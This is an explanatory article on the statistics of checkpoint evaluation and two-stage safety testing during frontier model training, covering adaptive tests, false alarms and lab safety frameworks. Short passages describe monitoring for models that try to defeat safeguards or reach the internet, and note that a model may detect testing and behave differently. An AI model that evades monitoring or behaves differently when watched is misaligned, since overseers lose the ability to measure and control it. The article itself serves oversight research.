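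If the two checkpoints had answered separate sets of 500 questions, the 4-point gain would have a margin of ±6.2 points and could easily be due to chance. When both answer the same questions, the developer can score each question +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 for no change. These scores have a variance of about 0.118, so the standard error is √(0.118 / 500), or 1.5 points. The margin is then ±3.0 points, so the 4-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Separate sets would need about 2,100 questions each to be equally precise.

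The saving depends on how strongly the two sets of answers correlate. If the correlation is r and both scores have about the same variance, the paired comparison needs a fraction 1 − r of the questions that an unpaired one would. In this example r is 0.76. Miller expects some positive correlation even between unrelated models, since they tend to get the same questions wrong, and two checkpoints from the same run should correlate more strongly.

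Reusing questions does not make the score itself more accurate. If the 500 questions happen to be easy, every checkpoint will score too high by a similar amount. The developer can then be confident about the 4-point gain without knowing whether the model's true score is 50% or 54%.

### Matching questions to ability

A question that every checkpoint gets right, or every checkpoint gets wrong, adds nothing to a comparison. Item response theory, which applies the curve behind the capability index to single questions, gives a way to find the useful ones. In its two-parameter form, a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

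p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a is its discrimination, the steepness of the curve. A question with low discrimination separates strong models from weak ones poorly, sometimes because its stored answer is wrong. Researchers estimate a and b for every question from the answers of many earlier models. They can then hold these values fixed and estimate a new model's ability.

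A question's Fisher information measures how much its answer helps to estimate a model's ability. It equals a²p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of answering correctly and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply p rises with ability. The information is highest when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability, and doubling a quadruples that maximum. An adaptive test asks the question that is most informative at the current ability estimate, updates the estimate and repeats.

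For example, suppose a test has three questions left and the current estimate is θ = 0, with a standard error of 1.

| Question | a | b | Information at θ = 0 | After a right answer to B (θ = 0.75) | After a wrong answer to B (θ = −0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | – | – |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The software presents question B. If the answer is right, the new estimate is the θ that best balances the earlier estimate against this answer. It solves θ = 2(1 − p) and is about 0.75. The standard error falls to about 0.72, and C, which was nearly useless before this answer, becomes the most informative question. If the answer to B is wrong, the estimate falls to −0.32 and the software presents A next instead of C.

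### How many questions these methods save

The earlier methods used item response theory to choose one short test for all models. tinyBenchmarks (2024) groups questions with similar parameters and keeps 100 per benchmark, which cuts MMLU's set of about 14,000 by more than 99%. metabench (2025) divides the range of abilities into bands and keeps the most informative question for each, an average of 143 per benchmark.

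Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, made the test adaptive and tried it on pretraining. They estimated question parameters from 102 models, then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other training runs. They measured how well a score on one benchmark predicted a checkpoint's rank on another benchmark of the same ability. They also added up the sizes of all the rises and falls between neighbouring checkpoints and divided by the overall gain, so a curve that never falls gets about 1. The results below are for 100 questions per benchmark, and lower is better.

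| Method | Error in predicted rank | Step-to-step variation |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, share correct | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 9.8 | 30.5 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Estimating ability made the scores better at predicting ranks, and choosing questions adaptively made them less noisy. tinyBenchmarks predicted ranks well, but its training curves were noisier than those from random questions, a serious fault in a test meant to detect changes. With the same number of questions, metabench predicted ranks about as well as the adaptive method (8.7 against 8.6), but its curves varied three times as much. The adaptive method also chose fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in a set of 100 MMLU questions, compared with 0.75 in a random set.

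Hofmann and colleagues also let the test stop once its standard error was small enough. On one benchmark it needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through, so any fixed number would have been too many at one stage or too few at another.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar system that shortens tests by about 90%. It picks at random from the five most informative questions, so that repeated tests don't always use the same few. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) returns to a fixed set of questions. It selects questions that predict the total score without duplicating each other, then uses regression to estimate that score. With 30 past models and 10% of the questions, its typical error was 1.9 points, compared with 2.4 for tinyBenchmarks' method and 3.5 for the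 average of a random sample. These errors are in benchmark points, so they aren't comparable with Hofmann and colleagues' errors in rank.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a way to predict scores even when the past models answered few questions, and not the same ones. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and found no fraction of questions that is safe to remove from every benchmark.

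A large developer has little reason to shorten a multiple-choice test, since 10,000 questions cost about $6 in the earlier example. Shorter agent tests would save substantial money, especially for outside evaluators, but in adaptive testing each task is chosen after the previous result, so the tasks must run one after another. If an attempt takes five and a half hours, 50 tasks in a row take more than 11 days, while a fixed set of 50 can run all at once. Ling and colleagues describe a compromise in which every model first runs the same small set of tasks, then a single batch chosen to suit that model. The two rounds would take about 11 hours.

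### When a new model is unlike the old ones

All these methods assume that the new model resembles the past ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested this assumption for 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. Each method could use 50 of a new model's answers to predict its score on the full benchmark. In one experiment, the past and new models were drawn at random from the same pool. In the other, the past models were the weakest half and the new ones the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in points.

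| Method, 50 questions | New models similar to past ones | New models stronger than past ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks' combined method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected random sample (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression was one of the best methods for models similar to those it was fitted on and one of the worst for stronger models. Adding questions hardly reduced its error on stronger models, which was still 11.1 points with 200 questions, while the plain average's error fell to 2.0. The regression was fitted to how weak models' answers to a few questions relate to their total scores, and that relationship was different for strong models.

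The direction of the error also matters in a safety test. Bowyer and colleagues found that their regression tended to predict scores that were too low for the best models. Such an error could keep a dangerous checkpoint's predicted score below the alert threshold while the prediction still looked precise.

Bowyer and colleagues replied that developers often test models much like earlier ones, including during training. When they held out a whole family of models, such as all of Meta's, their typical error barely changed. But they confirmed the failure on stronger models, where the typical error rose from 1.9 points to 11.4 and a random sample of questions did better. The error therefore seems to depend more on a model's strength than on who made it. For most of a training run, checkpoints are weaker than models that already exist, so short tests should work. They are likely to fail near the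 end, when a checkpoint passes the best earlier model and an accurate score matters most.

Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which gives the same maximum difficulty to every question that no past model answered correctly. The method therefore can't tell these questions apart, though they are the ones needed to measure a checkpoint that outperforms all past models. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly updating the parameters with results from new models.

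The corrected random sample in the table is the best solution so far. Suppose a checkpoint gets 60% on 50 random questions out of 1,000. A formula fitted to past models' results predicts 66% on those 50 and 62% on the other 950, so the sample was probably about 4 points too easy. The corrected estimate is 60 + 0.95 × (62 − 66), or 56.2%. If the predictions are poor, the correction mostly adds noise, but it doesn't consistently raise or lower the estimate, because the 50 questions were chosen at random. The benefit is modest, and on stronger models Zhang and colleagues got a lower error (3.1 points) by doubling the random sample to 100 questions instead.

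Another problem with tests of dangerous abilities is that few models may have taken them. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning by Jiang and colleagues that 30 models are too few to estimate question parameters well. Related questions also reduce precision, as they do for ordinary scores. The LessWrong post *enough is enough measuring diminishing returns to benchmark* points out that the information from several questions adds up fully only if a model's answers are linked by nothing except its ability. In real benchmarks, answers are linked in other ways too, so an adaptive test may stop before it is as precise as its formula suggests. Until enough models have taken a test, a developer would do better to run all of it, or a random sample of questions near the frontier.

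### Fifty chances of a false alarm

Even a well-designed test will give false alarms if a developer runs it often enough. Testing five abilities every week for ten weeks takes 50 checks. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Cutting the rate to 0.1% per check lowers that chance to about 5%. Dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of checks in this way is called a Bonferroni correction.

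The correction makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose a developer wants an alert when a model's true score passes 50%, and tests each checkpoint on 500 questions. A 5% false-alarm rate puts the alert threshold at 53.7%, and a checkpoint with a true score of 55% would trigger the alert 72% of the time. A 0.1% rate raises the threshold to 56.9%, and the same checkpoint would trigger it only 20% of the time. To get back to 72% while keeping the 0.1% rate, the test would need about 1,350 questions.

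*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found the same trade-off in software that monitors machine-learning systems' input data for changes. Over 30 days without real change, several detectors raised alerts on multiple days. A Bonferroni correction removed many of these false alerts but made the detectors less sensitive to real changes.

The 92% figure is a worst case for an alert on the score itself, because it assumes the model's true score is exactly 50% in all 50 checks. A checkpoint with a true score of 45% would reach 53.7% only about once in 20,000 tests. An alert for sudden jumps, however, has the full chance of a false alarm in every week without a jump. Hillebrandt suggested using randomisation to judge whether a jump was larger than chance would produce.

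### Stopping a test early

False alarms can also build up when testing a single checkpoint. If someone looks at the results after every 100 questions and stops as soon as the difference from the threshold seems significant, five looks raise a 5% false-alarm rate to about 14%. Sequential testing sets stricter limits for significance so that people can look early without raising the overall rate.

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) use a method from clinical trials that applies the same stricter limit each time the evaluator checks the results. With five checks, a result has to be 2.41 standard errors from the threshold instead of 1.96. The evaluator has to fix the number of checks in advance. Using results from 206 models that handle images and text, they needed only 20% of the questions to reach a margin of ±2.5 points.

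One of their rules suits alert thresholds especially well because it stops a test once the score is clearly above or below a chosen level. In one experiment, they stopped testing models that were clearly below 60 points and measured the rest to within ±2 points. This took 30% of the questions, compared with 50% when they measured every model to that precision. The rule saves the most questions when a model is far from the threshold, so tests would be short for most of a training run and get longer as the model approached a dangerous level.

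Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a method that lets the evaluator stop at any moment. The evaluator places imaginary bets against a possible score. To test whether the true score is 50%, the evaluator starts with $1, draws questions at random, and multiplies the money by 1.2 after each right answer and by 0.8 after each wrong one. If the true score is 50%, the money stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If a checkpoint gets 35 of its first 50 questions right, the money grows to $20.78, so the evaluator can reject 50% with an error rate of at most 5%.

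Repeating this for every possible score leaves a range of scores that the bets have not yet ruled out. A test that can stop at any time needs stronger evidence than one with a fixed length. A test planned from the start to have exactly 50 questions would have needed only 32 right answers to reject a score of 50%. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, propose to reduce this difference by calculating, after each result, how likely a planned full-length test would be to reject the claim. Hsu and Shekhar also tried to speed up their method by selecting which questions to ask, but on some datasets random choice worked better.

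### Checkpoints that share their errors

These methods control errors within one test, where answers to randomly drawn questions are close to independent. Results from successive checkpoints are correlated, because the checkpoints come from the same run, have similar strengths and weaknesses, and usually answer the same questions. In the agent benchmark with ten attempts per task, five sixths of the variance comes from the choice of tasks. If the same tasks stay hard, the errors of two neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of about 0.83.

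Shared errors lower the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 checks below 92%, but they make false alarms cluster. A developer might act only after two alarms in a row, expecting a false pair 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%). With a correlation of 0.83, a second false alarm would follow the first about half the time, so false pairs would be about ten times as common as expected. Confirming an alarm therefore requires new questions, because repeating the same ones on the next checkpoint would repeat much of the error.

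*Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) makes the same point about monitoring in general, where repeated tests are so dependent on each other that standard corrections don't fit. Its method uses simulations to find a threshold that limits the chance of any false alarm within a moving period. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) describes other targets, such as the chance of a false alarm before a fixed date, which makes sense for a training run with a planned end.

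Monitoring methods can also combine weak evidence from several checkpoints. One of the oldest, CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far each score exceeds its forecast, minus a small allowance, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. Suppose five checkpoints in a row beat their forecasts by 3, 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 3 points. None of these would set off an alert that requires 3.7 points. With an allowance of 1 point per checkpoint, however, the total rises to 2, 4.5, 6, 8.5 and 10.5, and passes a limit of 10 at the fifth checkpoint. An unusually easy set of questions could also push the total past the limit, so the forecast should come from scores on the same questions.

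To set the limit, a developer must know how the total behaves when nothing unusual happens. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) applied CUSUM and two similar methods to measurements from small training runs. It set each limit 10% above the highest value in four normal runs, and notes that this does not guarantee any particular false-alarm rate. A frontier developer would have to base its limit on earlier models or much smaller ones, which may behave differently.

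How many false alarms to accept depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts how often a checkpoint will give misaligned answers. The paper compares alarm thresholds using a score that gives twice as much weight to avoiding false alarms as to catching dangerous checkpoints. A threshold of 5% scored slightly better, but the paper uses 6% because the monitor then missed fewer of the checkpoints that the paper classed as dangerous. For a severe risk, the score should give much more weight to catching dangerous checkpoints, as long as an alarm leads first to another cheap test. If that test is multiple choice, a developer can accept a false alarm every week.

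## Using cheap tests to decide when to run expensive ones

A test that often gives false alarms can still be useful if developers use it only to choose which checkpoints need a slower examination. Most developers' policies rely on some version of this two-stage design. Software repeatedly runs proxy tests, which are cheap, indirect measures of a dangerous ability. When a score reaches an alert threshold, experts evaluate the checkpoint in depth.

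### From a threat to an alert threshold

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how AI companies try to catch dangers in models that don't exist yet. Evaluators begin with a threat, such as an attacker using a model to shut down a power company's network. They then choose precursor abilities, which they expect a model to gain before it can carry out the whole attack. One precursor might be finding a known flaw in a server and writing a program to exploit it. The evaluators build proxy tests for the precursors, such as 50 practice servers with planted flaws, and try to get each new model to pass. If a model passes, the company stops development or deployment until it has taken enough precautions.

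METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. The developer runs low-cost benchmarks and compares the results with a list of scores fixed in advance. While the model stays below every score on the list, low-cost tests are enough. If it reaches any of them, the developer evaluates it thoroughly before any restrictions apply. Models trained specially on chemical or biological data need closer study under the template, whatever their scores.

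METR wants proxy tasks that a model with the dangerous ability could almost certainly do. If a model fails such a task even after a serious effort to help it succeed, it probably lacks the ability. A model that passes may still lack the ability, because exploiting a practice server, for example, is much easier than shutting down a power company, so a pass is only a reason to look further.

To set the alert threshold, a developer needs to estimate what a dangerous model would score. METR asks for this estimate and for a lower score, the early warning threshold, below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The gap between the two scores has to allow for measurement error and for progress during the evaluation.

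Suppose a dangerous model would score about 70% on the practice servers, and scores rise by up to 3 points a week. If the test runs weekly and the in-depth evaluation takes four weeks, up to five weeks can pass between the precursor's appearance and the evaluation's result, and the score could rise by 15 points in that time. Allowing another 5 points for chance variation puts the alert threshold at 50%.

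The 70% is the least reliable number here because nobody has yet tested a model with the dangerous ability. Developers often use human experts' scores as a guide. On BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, METR lists scores of 38.4% for the average expert, 33% for OpenAI's o1 and 20% for GPT-4o. METR's template sets the alert thresholds well below all three scores.

### OpenAI's deep dives and Google DeepMind's early warnings

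OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) calls the cheap tests "scalable evaluations" and the more expensive follow-up work "deep dives". Scalable evaluations are automated proxy tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Deep dives provide further evidence through work such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators. For biological weapons, experts designed proxy tests around five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent.

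The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If a model reaches an indicative threshold, the group can decide that it has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. The group considers all the available evidence, including how reliable the tests are. The company's leadership can reject its recommendation.

The framework was designed mainly for decisions about deployment. OpenAI has to run the automated tests on every covered model before deployment, but it applies the framework to a checkpoint during development only if its forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk at that stage. OpenAI can therefore skip the automated tests during development because of a forecast, even though one reason to run them is to catch abilities that forecasts miss. OpenAI's 2023 framework had stricter written requirements, including tests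 at every doubling of effective compute. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, it also called for fine-tuning models for dangerous abilities before testing them.

OpenAI's later documents build on the 2025 Preparedness Framework without replacing its two stages, proxy tests and deep dives. When it published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI still used the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold to describe Astra and promised to extend the framework. The new measures it announced concerned monitoring, alignment and security, not how proxy tests lead to deep dives.

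Reaching an indicative threshold at OpenAI means a model may already have the dangerous ability, while Google DeepMind's early-warning alerts are meant to come before that point. In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level, but that a revised version might within months. The company sped up its work on safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro set off the same alert that November, again without reaching the dangerous level.

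OpenAI gets some lead time by having two capability thresholds, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, the company has warning that a successor may reach Critical. Before any model reaches High, the company has to rely on forecasts, and it says in its framework that it will start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

### How often an alarm is right

OpenAI says it wants evaluations with high precision and high recall. Recall is the share of dangerous checkpoints that set off an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. When dangerous checkpoints are rare, a test can have excellent recall but poor precision.

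Suppose 5% of checkpoints have crossed a capability threshold, and a proxy test gives the right result 90% of the time whether or not a checkpoint has crossed it. Out of 1,000 checkpoints, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has crossed the threshold | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Has not crossed it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are correct, or about 32%. Of the 860 checkpoints that raise no alarm, 5 are dangerous, or about 0.6%. The proxy reduces the number of in-depth evaluations from 1,000 to 140 and still flags 90% of the dangerous checkpoints.

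These percentages depend heavily on how common dangerous checkpoints are. Near the end of a run expected to reach the threshold, perhaps half of the checkpoints have crossed it. With the same proxy, 90% of alarms would then be correct, but 10% of silent results would miss a dangerous checkpoint. A developer who learned to trust silent results early in training would be relying on much weaker evidence by the end.

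Lowering the alert threshold makes a silent result more trustworthy but leads to more in-depth evaluations. Suppose a lower threshold catches 99% of the dangerous checkpoints but also sets off an alarm for 30% of the others. If 5% of checkpoints are dangerous, as before, a silent result is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But about 335 out of 1,000 checkpoints need an in-depth evaluation, and only 15% of those alarms are correct. If each evaluation takes a month of expert work, the experts will soon have a backlog, and staff may start to ignore the alarms because most are false.

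### Repeating a test that has a blind spot

Frequent testing would make up for an unreliable test if the test's misses were independent, because once one checkpoint in a training run has a dangerous ability, the later ones usually have it too. For example, if the last five checkpoints have crossed the threshold and the cheap test has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, it will miss all five in only 1 of 100,000 runs on average.

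The proxy might instead miss 10% of dangerous models because it doesn't measure what makes them dangerous. For example, a written virology test could miss a model that has learned to control laboratory equipment. The test would miss such a model at all five checkpoints, and would still miss it at 50. The chance of missing the danger for the whole run therefore stays at 10%, which is 10,000 times what it would be if the errors at the five checkpoints were independent.

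The 0.6% error rate for a silent result has the same limitation. It applies to a single checkpoint chosen at random, and ten silent results in a row don't reduce it much if the test misses the same ability each time. Writing new questions of the same kind reduces errors due to chance, but doesn't help detect an ability that none of the questions measure.

Adding a different kind of proxy can reduce the number of missed models. If a test of laboratory automation catches 80% of the models that the written test misses, the share that goes undetected falls from 10% to 2%. Each extra test also adds false alarms. If each of the two tests independently flags 10% of harmless checkpoints, together they flag 19%. Developers can also only add tests for threats they have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart consider this a particular problem with AI systems that act on their own, because a model may find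 a way to cause harm that no human evaluator has considered.

### Whether precursors appear early enough

Even a proxy that measures a precursor perfectly is useful only if the precursor appears well before the danger. In the earlier example of a 90-day run, weekly tests followed by a 30-day study can leave 37 days between the precursor's appearance and the study's result. If the danger appears on day 90, the precursor has to appear by day 53. At a steady rate of training, the model would use 1.7 times as much computation by day 90 as by day 53. If the danger appears on day 60, the precursor has to appear by day 23, and the model would use 2.6 times as much computation by day 60 as by day 23.

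Nobody knows how to predict this gap. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation, and infers that an increase of threefold or less could change the risk from a model. In the example run, a fivefold increase could last from day 18 to day 90, which leaves time for a study, or from day 2 to day 10, which is too short for one.

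In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart distinguish two ways warnings can fail. A dangerous ability may follow its precursor so quickly that it appears before the next test. Or the two may appear together because they come from the same underlying improvement. Frequent cheap tests can catch the precursor in the first case, but no testing schedule can provide a warning in the second.

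The gap can also close without further training. On CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. When researchers gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71% in a single attempt. A developer who measured the gap only in training computation would have missed this increase.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers cannot yet justify assuming a sufficient gap. They propose that developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review them. If the justification is inadequate, they propose that developers stop developing high-risk systems. They think many of these assumptions cannot be justified today, so applying the rule strictly would halt a great deal of frontier development.

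The strongest argument for the assumption is that many dangerous tasks are long sequences of steps that a model can also perform separately. Suppose a proxy has 5 steps, a real attack has 50 similar ones, and a single mistake causes either to fail.

| Chance of getting one step right | Success on the 5-step proxy | Success on the 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
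| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |

An alert threshold of 50% on the proxy would trigger when the model gets about 87% of steps right, at which point it would complete the attack only once in about 1,000 attempts. The same improvement drives both abilities here, but the short task gives a warning because the model can often pass it at a higher error rate. How long the warning lasts depends on how quickly training raises the model's accuracy per step from 87% to 99%.

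Barnett and Thiergart partly agree with this argument. They expect a model to learn basic programming before it can write complicated programs with hidden back doors. They also think evaluators could in principle justify proxies for misuse, because evaluators only have to understand the threat as well as human attackers do. The argument is weaker for a model acting on its own, because the model might find a method that needs none of the 50 steps.

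OpenAI's experience with cybersecurity supports the expected order of abilities. In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level in that area. On August 7, it determined that Astra might have reached Critical. The six months between these events is much longer than an in-depth evaluation takes.

But an early warning is of little use if the developer doesn't prepare in time, and OpenAI was not ready when the second warning came. In 2025, it had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, it was still planning the revision, and many research jobs had to wait while staff moved them to more secure systems.

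### When every model passes the proxies

As models improve, they eventually pass every proxy test. Passing sets off the alarm, so it then goes off for safe and dangerous checkpoints alike. If 5% of checkpoints are dangerous, only 5% of these alarms are correct, which is no better than choosing checkpoints at random. The developer can still argue that a model is safe, but needs evidence other than failure on an easier task.

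Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as a precaution. Its policy at the time required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out as clearly as it had for earlier models. The safeguards included filters that block help with such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

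Slower, in-depth tests can also give ambiguous results. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with access to Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The result shows that the model helped, but not whether the plans would have worked. A two-stage design therefore needs a rule for what to do when the second stage is inconclusive.

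OpenAI made similar decisions. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In 2026, it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity, without definitive proof that the model had reached the High level.

According to the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had reached the top of all the company's current cybersecurity tests and most of its automated tests of autonomous research. Anthropic also surveyed 16 of its staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. None of them thought it could within three months, even with better supporting tools. Their opinion is relevant evidence because they use the model every day, but they are not independent judges, since their company has a product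 to release. A developer also can't repeat such a survey for weekly checkpoints that nobody has worked with.

Developers can make a proxy test useful again by making it harder. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google DeepMind's older set of hacking tests, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish, so the newer set has room to show improvement. But harder tasks are closer to the dangerous capability itself, so developers get less warning when a model starts to solve them. Harder tasks also cost more to run, which gradually removes the advantage of a cheap test.

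A precautionary decision avoids the need for a better test, and at the levels Anthropic and OpenAI applied in 2025, the companies could still release their models with extra safeguards. Precaution is much more expensive at the next level. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company should halt further development of a model with Critical abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a saturated test were enough to trigger that rule, a company might have to stop its most valuable project without evidence that the model was dangerous. Otherwise, a dangerous model could continue training because nobody had built a test hard enough to identify it.

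### What an alarm should set off

When an alarm is right only a third of the time, the developer should respond with work that is useful even if the alarm is false, but shouldn't necessarily stop training. The developer can save the checkpoint, check the test for faults, and run a different proxy within hours. Meanwhile, it can restrict access to the weights and limit the model's access to tools it doesn't need.

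If the second proxy is also right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will confirm about 50 of the 140 alarms in the earlier example, and about 81% of those will be correct. But it will also wrongly clear 4 or 5 of the 45 dangerous checkpoints, so it has to be used carefully. A sensible compromise is to start an in-depth evaluation after the first alarm and use the second proxy to decide whether to pause training while that evaluation runs. Pausing the example run for a 30-day study would cost about $45 million in idle chips, so a second test that costs a few thousand dollars is worth running first.

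A pause also reduces how far ahead of the danger the precursor must appear. If training stops as soon as a weekly test raises an alarm, the model can train for only about 7 days after the precursor appears, instead of 37. Pausing is therefore most valuable when the gap between precursor and danger may be short.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three companies' policies all set conditions for halting development if safeguards are insufficient. Under METR's own, more specific template, a named person or team informs the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the organisation when a model reaches an alert threshold. The developer has four weeks from the start of the in-depth evaluation to confirm that its security matches the model's abilities. If it can't, it halts further frontier development until it can.

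*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) reports that, under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases for training, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert from the monitoring system within a set time. The alerts are triggered by signs of misbehaviour, such as an attempt to defeat a safeguard, rather than by a capability score. If an alert never reaches the right people, as happened with early signs before the Hugging Face break-in, training stops by default.

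A developer could apply the same rule to capability alarms by pausing training only when nobody responds. In the earlier example, pausing after every alarm would stop training unnecessarily about two thirds of the time. Pausing only after an unanswered alarm would rarely interrupt training at a company where someone is always on duty, and it would still prevent an alarm from going unread for weeks.

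OpenAI doesn't wait for an acknowledgement before acting on the most urgent signals. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The system that carries out such stops, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the output if the system itself fails. An automatic stop is suitable here because internet contact is a clear breach that software can detect directly, whereas a high score on a proxy needs interpretation.

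People still have to decide whether a run should start or resume. Under the September guidelines, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders in research and safety then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing all affected runs if a new problem undermines the safety case. A capability alarm could be such a problem if the case depended on the model lacking that capability.

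OpenAI combined several of these measures in its response to Astra. Besides its two-week pause in RL, it kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. It also applied its strictest security to work with Astra and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic that month considered a pause unnecessary for its own models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Companies with different protections can reasonably respond differently to an alarm, but outsiders then have to judge the protections as well as the test results.

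Some training of Astra continued under the new security rules, although the 2025 framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had said only that Astra "may" have reached that level, and the framework lets the company make the final determination. METR's template gives developers less discretion. If a developer can't produce reasonably strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it must put the required protections in place, and halt development if necessary until they are.

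## What a checkpoint's score leaves out

An alert threshold gives no protection if the score compared with it is wrong. A score from the middle of a training run can be too low because training is unfinished or a quick test didn't bring out everything the model can do, or too high because its training data included the questions. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't correct any of these errors.

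### The jump at the end of pretraining

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. Developers often keep it high for most of pretraining, so that the model learns quickly, and lower it towards zero near the end. Each update partly reflects the peculiarities of one batch of text, so at a high learning rate the weights keep overshooting good values. When the updates get smaller, the weights settle and scores can rise abruptly.

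*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a Japanese model with 8 billion parameters. At three points in the first phase of pretraining, the researchers copied the model and lowered the learning rate to zero on the copy only. The copy's scores rose rapidly each time. Scores also rose sharply when the learning rate fell at the end of the second phase, especially on school maths problems and a set of reasoning tasks. A test of the checkpoint just before the learning rate fell would have missed all of this improvement.

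A trial decay like this shows what the model would score if pretraining ended now, but it is expensive. Each took 100,000 steps, or 3.3% of a 3-million-step phase. The same share of the 90-day example run would cost $4.7 million and occupy all 32,000 chips for three days. Thirteen weekly trials would add more than 40% to the cost of the run.

Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints gives a similar result almost for free. Suppose a developer saves four checkpoints, and the updates between them are g₁, g₂ and g₃. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the first checkpoint, the fourth is θ₀ − g₁ − g₂ − g₃, and the average of all four is

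θ₀ − (¾g₁ + ½g₂ + ¼g₃)

In an average of checkpoints, later updates count for less and less, much as they would if the learning rate had been falling. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule for weighting the checkpoints to imitate any steadily falling learning rate. The match is only approximate, because a lower learning rate would have changed the later updates themselves.

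The approximation works well in practice. Tian and colleagues ran real trial decays after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, each lasting 100 billion tokens. Averages of four checkpoints from the same stretch of training closely matched their benchmark results. In another experiment, an average of eight checkpoints beat a single one by 1.8 points on general knowledge and 2.9 on maths.

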